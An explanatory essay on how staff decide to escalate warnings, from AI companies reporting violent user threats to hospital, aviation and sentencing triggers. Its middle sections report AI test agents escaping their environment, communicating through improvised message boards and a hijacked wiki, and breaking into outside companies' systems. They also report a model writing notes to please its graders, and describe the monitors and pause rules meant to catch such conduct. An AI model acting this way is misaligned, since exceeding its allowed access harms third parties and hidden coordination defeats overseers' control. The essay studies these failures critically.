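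In December, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reported the third case, in which a man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic gave his messages and data to the FBI, and South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials. A threat from another continent is hard to describe as imminent, so Anthropic's reviewers probably don't require a threat to be imminent before reporting it. Two of the three threats were against Anthropic itself. Reviewers might take threats to their own colleagues more seriously, but three cases are too few to tell.

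In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) objects that Anthropic's policies don't specify who decides, how fast, against what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet about the first two cases. The San Francisco case illustrates the problem with speed. The user made his threat on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the police at nine the following Tuesday morning. A spokesperson described this as the process "working as intended". The call would have come too late if the man had meant to act that weekend.

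### What an unnecessary call costs

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit causes people and their families. Privacy and distress are easy to underrate after a mass shooting. Officers who arrive at a home expecting a gunman may badly frighten someone in a mental health crisis or misread what that person does. Even if the visit is calm, the user learns that a stranger has read their private messages.

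Reporting users to the police can also harm users who are never reported. People who treat a chatbot as a diary may stop writing down violent thoughts once they learn that reviewers can pass what they write to the police. Most of those thoughts would never have led to violence, and some of the users might have accepted a suggestion to get help. The British helpline staff worried about losing callers' trust for the same reason. If dangerous users also stop writing down such thoughts, a lower threshold for reporting will catch fewer of them than the table above suggests.

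A company can reduce these problems by giving reviewers an option between banning an account and calling the police. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's article on teen safety. This rule is fairly exact because the alert follows from the ban, so nobody has to also judge whether violence is imminent. The alert helps only if a parent has linked the account and it is safe to tell them.

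### What the law asks of therapists

Therapists have faced this problem for half a century. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further action to detain him. Nobody warned the woman, and about two months later he killed her.

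In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. A 1985 California statute narrowed this duty by making therapists liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The statute protects therapists who make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Laws in other American states differ, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

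California's test still requires judgment about what counts as "serious" and "reasonably identifiable", but it doesn't require the threat to be imminent. A therapist whose patient threatens to kill a neighbour next year can't stay silent just because next year is far away. However, a patient who describes violence without an identifiable victim may not trigger the duty, so the test might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge user either, depending on what she wrote.

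Canada's supreme court requires imminence but reads the word broadly. *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case from British Columbia, concerned a psychiatrist whom a defence lawyer had hired to examine an accused man. The court held that confidentiality could be broken if there was a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. It added that a clear threat could be imminent even if the person vowed to carry it out three years later, on leaving prison. By that standard, a gap of eight months would not have ruled out a referral, although the threat also had to be clear, and the chats may not have met that requirement.

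The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist has met the patient, knows some of their history and can ask what they meant. An account reviewer at a service with hundreds of millions of users reads text from a stranger who may be writing a novel. Courts based the therapist's duty on a special relationship with the patient, and it is far from settled whether a chatbot company has one with its users. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

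If companies had a legal duty to report, they would no longer decide whether to have a threshold, but their reviewers would still have to apply one. The Pennsylvania paediatricians had such a duty and still disagreed widely about when it applied. If the law also protected companies that report, as California protects therapists who give a warning, companies would risk little by making an unnecessary report but a great deal by missing a necessary one. They would probably report far more people than they do now, and the police would have to decide which reports to take seriously.

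## When engineers saw AI agents misbehave and had to decide whether to escalate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs about six weeks earlier. Like the engineer with the 3:12 log entry, they had to judge whether an agent's odd behaviour was worth somebody else's time.

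### What staff saw and decided

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service, which nobody had intended. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom it told.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the shared service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

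The agents kept using the service so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the vulnerability they had found and rebuilt the service. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents talking to each other.

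The break-in at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate a test, and on 20 July they realised that the intruder was probably their own agents. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for a week.

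OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, published the same day, OpenAI wrote "could have", which concedes that things might have gone differently but not, as "should have" does, that somebody made a mistake.

### The on-call decision of 27 June

Unlike the engineer, the on-call staff investigated what they had seen and got the facts largely right. They knew which test was responsible and that its agents were using the service in a way nobody had planned. But they decided this was no reason to stop.

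The decision is easier to understand if the on-call staff were looking for an outside attacker. A hacking test should produce suspicious network activity, so tracing the alert to a test may have seemed to explain it. They may also have asked whether any rule obliged them to stop the test, rather than whether stopping was advisable, since they concluded that it was "not required". Either way, the test would continue unless somebody made a case against it. OpenAI says that the on-call staff "advised", so it is unclear who had the formal power to stop the test, but the staff's judgment seems to have decided the outcome.

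Stopping that one test might not have prevented the break-in, which came from tests that OpenAI restarted ten days later. But somebody who stops a test usually has to explain why, so senior people might have learned about the message board a week before they had to decide whether to restart.

This decision is easy to miss in OpenAI's own account. The alert of 27 June appears in its technical report, but not in the report's table of key events or the timeline in its blog post. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) nevertheless highlighted the alert on the day the report came out.

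Staff may also have been used to agents misbehaving. A senator's letter to OpenAI, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), quotes a staff member who told *Time* magazine that the breach felt from outside like "a big warning shot", but also mentioned related incidents inside the company. If agents often break small rules during training, one more agent in the wrong place doesn't stand out, much as damaged seals had stopped standing out at NASA. One remark to a magazine is weak evidence for this, but OpenAI also describes cheating by models in training as a long-standing problem that it constantly patches.

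### Missing monitors or missing messages

A technical explanation for the late response is that OpenAI did not run its monitors on these tests. The monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Before the incident, OpenAI used them on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

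That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after learning what the agents did. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them. Staff had already received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued after the first and resumed two days after the second.

The other explanation is that the people leading the response had not heard that agents were using the message board, or didn't see why it mattered, although at least one team and a group of on-call responders had seen it by 5 July. So they treated the outage as a software flaw and fixed it. If they had known that agents in separate tests were cooperating, they would have had reason to worry about the agents' behaviour as well, and to ask what the agents would try next. The agents found another way onto the internet within about a day of the restart.

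Missing monitors better explain why nobody noticed the break-in while it was happening. They don't explain the restart, because people at OpenAI already had the relevant facts and needed no new technology to share them. OpenAI admits to both failings, and lists "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" among the causes.

It is harder to establish whether vague rules caused the second failing, because OpenAI hasn't published the instructions its on-call staff were following. Its planned remedies suggest that thresholds for escalation and responsibilities were unclear. OpenAI says it will define which behaviours require escalation, identify "with more specificity" which teams must take part in a response, and clarify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. It also says that agents' misbehaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety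 or security incident. But the late-May team may have had clear instructions and not followed them, or it may have reported what it saw to somebody who did nothing, as happened to the helicopter pilots in Iraq.

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic protections would have prevented incidents like this one. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that the company had lacked adequate security controls and that its models had advanced faster than it expected. Better isolation might have made the mistaken decision of 27 June harmless.

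Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. It asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July. That covered what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not the sighting in late May, the advice of 27 June or the response of 5 July. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, says that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for continued access. More may come out through the courts or state governments, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and others have asked it to preserve documents.

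### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI has since connected its monitors to a system that alerts researchers and security engineers, and aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts, such as those about breaches of a critical security boundary, go out at any hour, and the researchers and engineers may end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

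In June, a test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, a test pauses unless somebody shows that it is safe, so a responder who feels unsure no longer has to persuade anyone. OpenAI was also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, such as when the responder is asleep at night.

Suppose, as an invented example, that responders receive 200 severe alerts, of which ten are real, and that within half an hour they can clear 70% of the 190 false ones. Under the new rule they would pause the other 67 runs, 57 of them unnecessarily. Under the opposite rule, a run continues unless somebody proves danger. Suppose responders could do that in time for only four of the ten real alerts. The new rule would then stop six more dangerous runs but cause 57 needless pauses. It is the better rule if letting a dangerous run continue does more than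 about ten times the harm of a needless pause. After the July breach OpenAI paused much of its frontier training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, so the real ratio of harms could easily be far higher than ten.

The rule may not have changed the decision of 27 June, because it applies to the new monitors' most severe alerts and that day's alert came from an ordinary security tool. OpenAI is working on escalation triggers that would also cover security signals, but somebody would still have to decide whether the alert was a false positive. The on-call staff had shown that no outsider was attacking but that an agent was doing something it shouldn't, so the answer would depend on whether "false positive" means no outside attack or no misbehaviour by an agent. Two responders who read the term differently could both meet the 30-minute limit and still disagree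 about whether to pause.

"Expected to pause" is also weaker than "must pause". OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it didn't name those people publicly. The rules for restarting matter as much as the rules for pausing, since OpenAI stopped its tests in July and then resumed them too soon.

When OpenAI announced the rule, it didn't say how often responders had received severe alerts or paused a run. Fried and Sabin's article on the incidents that OpenAI disclosed three weeks later describes what the models did but not how quickly staff stopped them. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know the number of severe alerts, the share that led to a pause, and how many of the alerts cleared by staff later turned out to be real. The last figure is the most important, because a team that has been through many needless pauses will be tempted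 to clear the next alert faster.

### The wiki incident

Meanwhile, another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts there by AI agents, which had used the site since 24 May to pass each other answers and tips. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network started browsing the site the way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day.

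The researchers infer that OpenAI employees discovered the activity and shut it down. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew about its agents' improvised message board six days before the on-call staff decided that another one was no reason to stop a test. By the time the tests resumed on 7 July, as many as three groups, including the late-May team, had seen agents communicating in ways they shouldn't. Each group may have thought the incident it saw was isolated, unlike the silent observers in the earlier calculation, who relied on one another to speak up.

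OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident until Reuters reported it in September. In a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full, OpenAI then said it had considered the incident an example of misalignment "similar to the ones we'd shared". It had treated misalignment mostly as a research question, to write up in research publications. But it had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, so it followed its usual procedure for those and went public the day after finding out. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community yet had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

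So OpenAI kept quiet largely because of how it had classified the event. It had some grounds for its choice. Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents had not broken into it, and the company had already published examples of agents behaving badly. One of its earlier posts, quoted by thezvi, described unwanted behaviour by a model during limited internal use. But a reader of such a post would not have guessed that agents had filled a stranger's website with thousands of messages. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines the relevant events as those that harmed or could have harmed people, property or the environment. Under a test like that, it wouldn't matter whether OpenAI classified the wiki incident as research or security.

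Other facts make the lack of a standard a weaker excuse. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, says he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer. Nolan also writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which doesn't rule out pressure from other executives. If the employees are right, they had already recognised the problem, and a clearer definition of a reportable incident would have helped mainly by making silence harder to defend. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report on the wiki from OpenAI but wouldn't say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case doesn't fit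 cleanly into either of the EU code's relevant categories.

### Six days, twelve days or longer

On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment, along with six more incidents. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. A case then goes onto one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
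| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed limit reported |

Fried and Sabin add that OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, and that security or legal obligations can delay the details. If employees think an incident should be public but are overruled, they can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI says it favours openness even when it isn't sure how much an incident matters.

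This would have made the wiki harder to overlook, because an employee could have flagged it without first deciding whether it belonged to research or security. But the longest track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. The wiki and Hugging Face incidents both involved third parties, so the firm deadlines apply least to the incidents that concern outsiders most. Whoever chooses the track also decides whether there is a deadline. The appeal to senior leadership would not help much in a case like the one the employees described to Reuters, in which executives themselves wanted silence.

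The six incidents also suggest that misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but the earliest incident happened in October, so staff seem to have discovered it at least four months after it happened. A deadline of six business days starts only once somebody notices something and thinks it worth flagging.

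### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic's case involved less individual judgment, at least at the start. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, and the models' prompts stated that they had none. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

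Neither company had noticed the incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, so nobody at Anthropic had faced a decision like the one on 27 June. According to CTech, real-time monitoring existed but wasn't set up to catch this scenario, again because of a misunderstanding with a partner. Responsibility may have been unclear, as it was for the unchecked valve, with each company assuming that the other had closed the connection. Anthropic now wants its testing partners to verify before every test that the environment is isolated, and to write limits into the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").

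Once Anthropic's staff started looking, they acted quickly. They stopped all cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review, when they had found only transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. They confirmed the three incidents the next day and began contacting the affected organisations three days after that. This compares well with OpenAI's response in June, but Anthropic's staff had the advantage of already knowing what had happened to Hugging Face, so an agent with unexpected internet access looked far more alarming in late July than it had a month earlier.

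Their quick search also skipped a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found this set while collecting transcripts to share with METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, far more than human reviewers could read. Claude examined these more closely and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents comprised seven test runs, or fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts.

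Anthropic also changed its mind about what kind of failure this was. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. METR is investigating with wider access than it had at OpenAI, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

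The most direct evidence of individual judgment going wrong at Anthropic comes from training. Models learn in practice environments, some of which accidentally reward cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to review each one that the automated monitors flagged. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that reviewers in some cases dismissed flagged environments as false positives, so flawed ones stayed in use for too long. Anthropic suspects that imperfect quality control of this kind may have contributed to the July incidents.

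Lipsky would expect this of people with too many cases, and the error model predicts it when reviewers see mostly false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags reviewers dismissed, or whether the reviewers were overworked, misunderstood the criteria or made mistakes. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which suggests that the old ones left a good deal to reviewers' judgment. It had also frozen changes to its environments for about a month in April and flagged over 10% of the environments in use, returning them to use only after repairs.

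Staff judgment worked better in February, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Someone noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders, so it discarded three days of training and changed the environments. The sign was at least as slight as an agent opening the wrong folder, and a fixed rule probably wouldn't have covered it.

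### Raising a concern inside a lab

OpenAI's staff had an official way to raise concerns throughout the summer. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January, defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm. It lists unsafe behaviour by a model as an example, so the late-May sighting could have qualified. The policy forbids retaliation and allows anonymous reports.

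OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns through normal business channels first, because evaluating them takes a lot of context. If that doesn't work, staff can go to the compliance team, which consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee "as appropriate". The team's main task is to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which would have been useful to check on 6 July, the day before the tests resumed.

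However, somebody would have had to think of the sighting as a concern that colleagues weren't dealing with. OpenAI tells staff to report suspected misconduct even if they aren't sure it counts, but it asks them to come forward with safety concerns if discussion has failed and the issue needs further attention. An engineer who has seen one agent behave oddly may not have discussed it with anyone, and so may not feel that discussion has failed.

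OpenAI also promises less for safety concerns than for reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no such times for a safety concern, and says that reviewing one is not a formal investigation. The difference may be reasonable, because a safety concern is often an honest disagreement about a hard decision, whereas an accusation of fraud needs an investigator. But the July tests resumed two days after the outage, and a review with no deadline could easily have finished too late.

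Employees can also go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. Going to the press is riskier because the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and European law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. The employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki may therefore have put their jobs at risk.

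## Whether fixed triggers do better than judgment

OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule replaces part of a responder's judgment with a fixed trigger, a condition that calls for a set action whenever it occurs. Hospitals and airlines have used fixed triggers for decades. American federal courts had fairly strict sentencing rules until 2005, when judges got much of their discretion back. Experience in all three fields suggests that triggers change what people do, but that people often ignore them. Evidence that triggers improve outcomes is much harder to find.

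### Medical emergency teams

Patients whose hearts stop in hospital have often had abnormal vital signs for hours beforehand, and a nurse who notices the signs must decide whether to disturb a doctor. In 1989 a Sydney hospital introduced a medical emergency team to make this decision easier. If a patient meets a written criterion, ward staff call the team, which has intensive-care skills.

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) tested fixed triggers in 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve hospitals, chosen at random, introduced a medical emergency team, while the other 11 carried on as before. The criteria for calling the team included a pulse below 40 or above 140, fewer than 5 or more than 36 breaths a minute, and systolic blood pressure below 90. Staff could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient who met none of the numerical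 limits.

Over six months, hospitals with the new team had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 with the team and 5.86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One reason may be that staff often didn't call the team. They called for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, also reports that fewer than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care had met the criteria, so even if staff had always called when the criteria were met, more than half of these patients would have been missed. Together, these figures imply that the criteria led to a call for at most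 15% of urgent admissions.

The protocol adds that in both groups, about 90% of patients who met the criteria were referred to intensive-care teams, so the trigger may have added little to what staff already did. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* lists explanations from the MERIT investigators, including that the trial was too small and too short, and that cardiac arrest teams in the comparison hospitals often did the same job as the new teams.

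Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell in both groups during the trial. A hospital that had introduced a team and compared its results before and after would probably have credited the team with the fall. Later pooled studies are more favourable to such teams than MERIT was, but any that compared hospitals with their own earlier results could have the same flaw.

### Why staff did not call

*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviews 31 studies of how ward staff notice and report patients who are getting worse. Nine of the studies measured how often staff called the rapid response team late or not at all for patients whose records showed that they met the criteria for a call. The rates ranged from 21% to 57%.

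In one of these studies, the most common reason for not calling the team was that staff believed they had the situation under control. In a Canadian survey, 76% of nurses said they would alert the patient's doctor before calling the team, and 15% feared criticism. Many staff still relied on their own judgment and treated the criteria as one more thing to weigh, and some still felt they needed a doctor's permission.

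In one hospital study, 62% of patients died within 30 days when staff called for help late, compared with 42% when staff called on time. Late calls may have caused some of these deaths, but staff may also have called late for patients whose condition was harder to recognise or treat.

Sometimes staff could not apply the criteria because nobody had taken the measurements. Most studies that looked at breathing rates found them in only 14–17% of records. In a simulation, only 11% of trained nurses correctly calculated a score that combines several vital signs. But practice can improve. Five years after one team began work, the share of late calls had fallen from 40% to 22%.

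### Alerts from a computer

A computer can do the calculation and raise the alarm. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied a system at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. Every hour, software estimates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts one of the hospital's rapid-response nurses, who have no regular patients. That nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor, who decides on treatment.

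The hospitals adopted the system in stages. Among patients whose risk reached 8%, those in hospitals already using the system were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than those in hospitals not yet using it, after adjustment for differences between the patients. Before adjustment, the death rates were 15.8% and 20.4%, according to Kaiser Permanente (2020). The order of adoption was not random for most of the hospitals, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

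The software catches only about half of the patients who deteriorate, which is not obviously better than MERIT's criteria. If the system did save lives, it may have done so because a particular nurse had the job of responding to every alert.

Randomised trials give less reason for confidence. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, reviewed 28 trials of these technologies and found no clear effect on deaths. For alerts based on fixed rules, their best estimate was a 9% reduction in the odds of death, but the results were compatible with anything from a 65% reduction to more than double the odds. They warn against concluding that alerts don't work, because the trials were too small to tell. They also suggest that an accurate alert can fail if "responsibility for action is unclear" or if it arrives after staff have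 recognised the problem.

Two much larger trials, which Yin and colleagues did not include in their main comparison, had better results. One tested alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in about 60,000 admissions to Saudi hospitals. According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died with the alerts and 3.1% without them, but after statistical adjustment the alerts appeared to lower the risk of death by 15%. The adjustment was necessary partly because the trial took place during the pandemic, and patients in the alert group were more than twice as likely to arrive with COVID-19. The alert group also had more patients who newly needed dialysis and more infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment.

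The other trial, of a system called CONCERN, covered 74 hospital units and also about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it. CONCERN still uses nurses' judgment. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that it calculates risk partly from how often and when nurses check on a patient. Worried nurses check more often, so the score can rise before anyone decides to call for help. An AI company could similarly raise an alert when several engineers open the same agent's log, even if none of them reports a problem.

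### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Airlines have a more exact rule for landing. By a set height, commonly 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, an aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach is "unstable" and the crew must go around, meaning they climb away and try again.

Crews almost never go around when an approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, report that 3.5–4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95–97% of those. In 10,000 approaches, about 375 would be unstable, and crews would go around on about 15 of them. They roughly estimate that going around could prevent about half of all accidents.

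The project surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why. Pilots who had recently both continued an unstable approach and gone around were randomly assigned to describe one or the other. On a six-point scale, those who described continuing rated the risk 2.4 on average, and those who described going around rated it 4.2. The pilots who described continuing may have played down the risk afterwards because they had landed safely. Pilots in general also considered the criteria unrealistic. For example, they thought they could still correct their speed at around 500 feet.

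Fear of punishment for going around explains little about why pilots continue unstable approaches, since only 3–7% of pilots said their company reprimanded anyone for going around. But no more than half said their company reprimanded pilots for continuing an unstable approach. Colleagues may have mattered more, since 56% of pilots who had gone around remembered somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who had continued.

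Following the rule every time would also create risks. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. If crews went around on all 375 unstable approaches, they would have about 37 of these outcomes instead of one or two. The survey did not measure how dangerous the 360 landings that crews now continue are, so it cannot show whether the extra go-arounds would be worthwhile.

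Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend changing the rule as well as enforcing it. Suppose a crew must go around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. The company could let the crew agree before the descent to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway, but hold them to seven on a short, wet one. Pilots would still use judgment, but before they were under pressure to land. Curtis later told Premium on Safety (2020) that crews slightly outside the limits could continue if they reasonably expected to be within them at the next checkpoint. This is more realistic, but it also lets a crew that wants to land argue that it will meet the limits in time.

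A few airlines reported that their crews went around almost every time the rule required it, so high compliance is possible. The report suggests that automatic cockpit warnings could be the most effective single improvement. It also recommends that managers set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

### When sentencing guidelines became advisory

American federal courts moved in the opposite direction. For almost two decades, the Federal Sentencing Guidelines largely determined the range of sentences a judge could impose. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made them advisory.

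Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) explains that courts generally assign cases at random, so judges in the same city should get similar cases. If their sentences differ consistently, the judges are probably the reason. In a 2013 version of the article, Yang found that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory.

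Other researchers dispute that *Booker* made sentencing less equal. Starr (2024), in *Did Booker Increase Disparity?*, calls the evidence unpersuasive. *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (American Judges Association, 2013) presents a study that followed cases from arrest to sentence and found no evidence that racial disparity had increased. This finding doesn't contradict Yang, because the gap between judges can grow while the average gap between racial groups stays the same. The Supreme Court also gave judges more freedom in later rulings, so some changes after 2005 may not be due to *Booker*.

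Larger differences between judges don't show that sentences became worse on average. Suppose the binding guidelines made sentences 12 months too long on average, with a standard deviation of 3 months between judges. The average squared error would be 12² + 3² = 153. If judges with more freedom gave sentences that were only 6 months too long on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months, the average squared error would be 6² + 6² = 72. The standard deviation would have doubled, but the average squared error would have fallen by more than half. Defendants could still reasonably object that their sentence depended more on which judge they got.

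The study that followed cases from arrest also found that decisions before sentencing, such as charging and plea bargaining, can substantially affect disparities. A strict rule for judges therefore leaves much discretion with prosecutors, who choose the charge the rule applies to.

### What a trigger needs

A trigger needs a condition that somebody or something measures. An exact limit on breathing rate did not help patients whose breathing nobody had counted. A trigger also needs a named person to respond, such as Kaiser's rapid-response nurse. Ward nurses who could call either a doctor or an emergency team often tried the doctor first.

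What happens if nobody decides in time matters at least as much as the trigger. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable approach and go around, but if the crew just carries on, the plane will land. A rule that tells staff to pause an AI test has the same weakness, because the test continues if nobody acts. An automatic pause would remove that weakness.

People also need protection when they raise false alarms. The water-utility crews found it easy to hand back jobs partly because the office didn't ask them to give a reason. But pilots already had this protection and still landed, so protection alone is not enough.

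Finally, somebody has to review the cases that the trigger or the staff missed. In the MERIT data, some patients met the criteria but staff made no call. Getting staff to follow the rule would address this. Other patients needed intensive care without ever meeting the criteria, and fixing that takes a better rule. A company that reviewed only the alerts its staff had acted on would miss both problems.

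### Alert fatigue and gaming

The main drawback of a sensitive trigger is alert fatigue, where people get so many alerts that they stop taking them seriously. Of every 100 patients exactly at Kaiser's threshold, about 8 would deteriorate in the next 12 hours and 92 would not. Responding to all of them is worthwhile if a missed case is at least 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary response (92 ÷ 8). But responding takes a lot of work, and staff would usually find nothing wrong. For this reason, Kaiser has its remote nurses screen the alerts instead of showing them to ward staff.

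British hospitals use a warning score that calls for a medical review at 5 points or more. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports concern that doctors on call would get an unmanageable number of alerts. Some hospitals therefore let senior nurses hold back an alert, for instance if the patient already has a treatment plan. Nurses may also escalate a patient who scores below 5.

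A more sensitive trigger can lead a team to find fewer real dangers. Suppose that ten real dangers arise in a day and that the team can properly check 40 alerts. A strict trigger produces 40 alerts, including six of the dangers, and the team finds all six. A more sensitive one produces 100 alerts, including nine of the dangers. If the team checks only 40 of these, chosen at random, it will find between three and four dangers on average. In one study that Difonzo reviewed, failures to call the emergency team were more common under automated monitoring (81%) than under traditional monitoring (53%). Automated monitoring may have recorded failures that would otherwise have been missed, but it didn't ensure that staff acted.

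People can also game a fixed trigger by satisfying its wording but defeating its purpose. A responder with 30 minutes to clear an alert can write "wrong file path" in the 29th minute without having checked. A manager can avoid alerts by changing what counts as one. Airlines that spoke to the go-around project said their flight-data programs flagged an approach only if it exceeded more than one limit, although most airlines' rules require a go-around when an approach exceeds one. They may have had good technical reasons, but as a result managers don't see many of the approaches that broke the rule. Neither the hospital studies nor the pilot survey measured deliberate gaming, so it is unclear how common it is.

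### Rewriting "escalate significant anomalies"

The engineer's company could replace "escalate significant anomalies" with a rule like this:

| Part | New wording |
|---|---|
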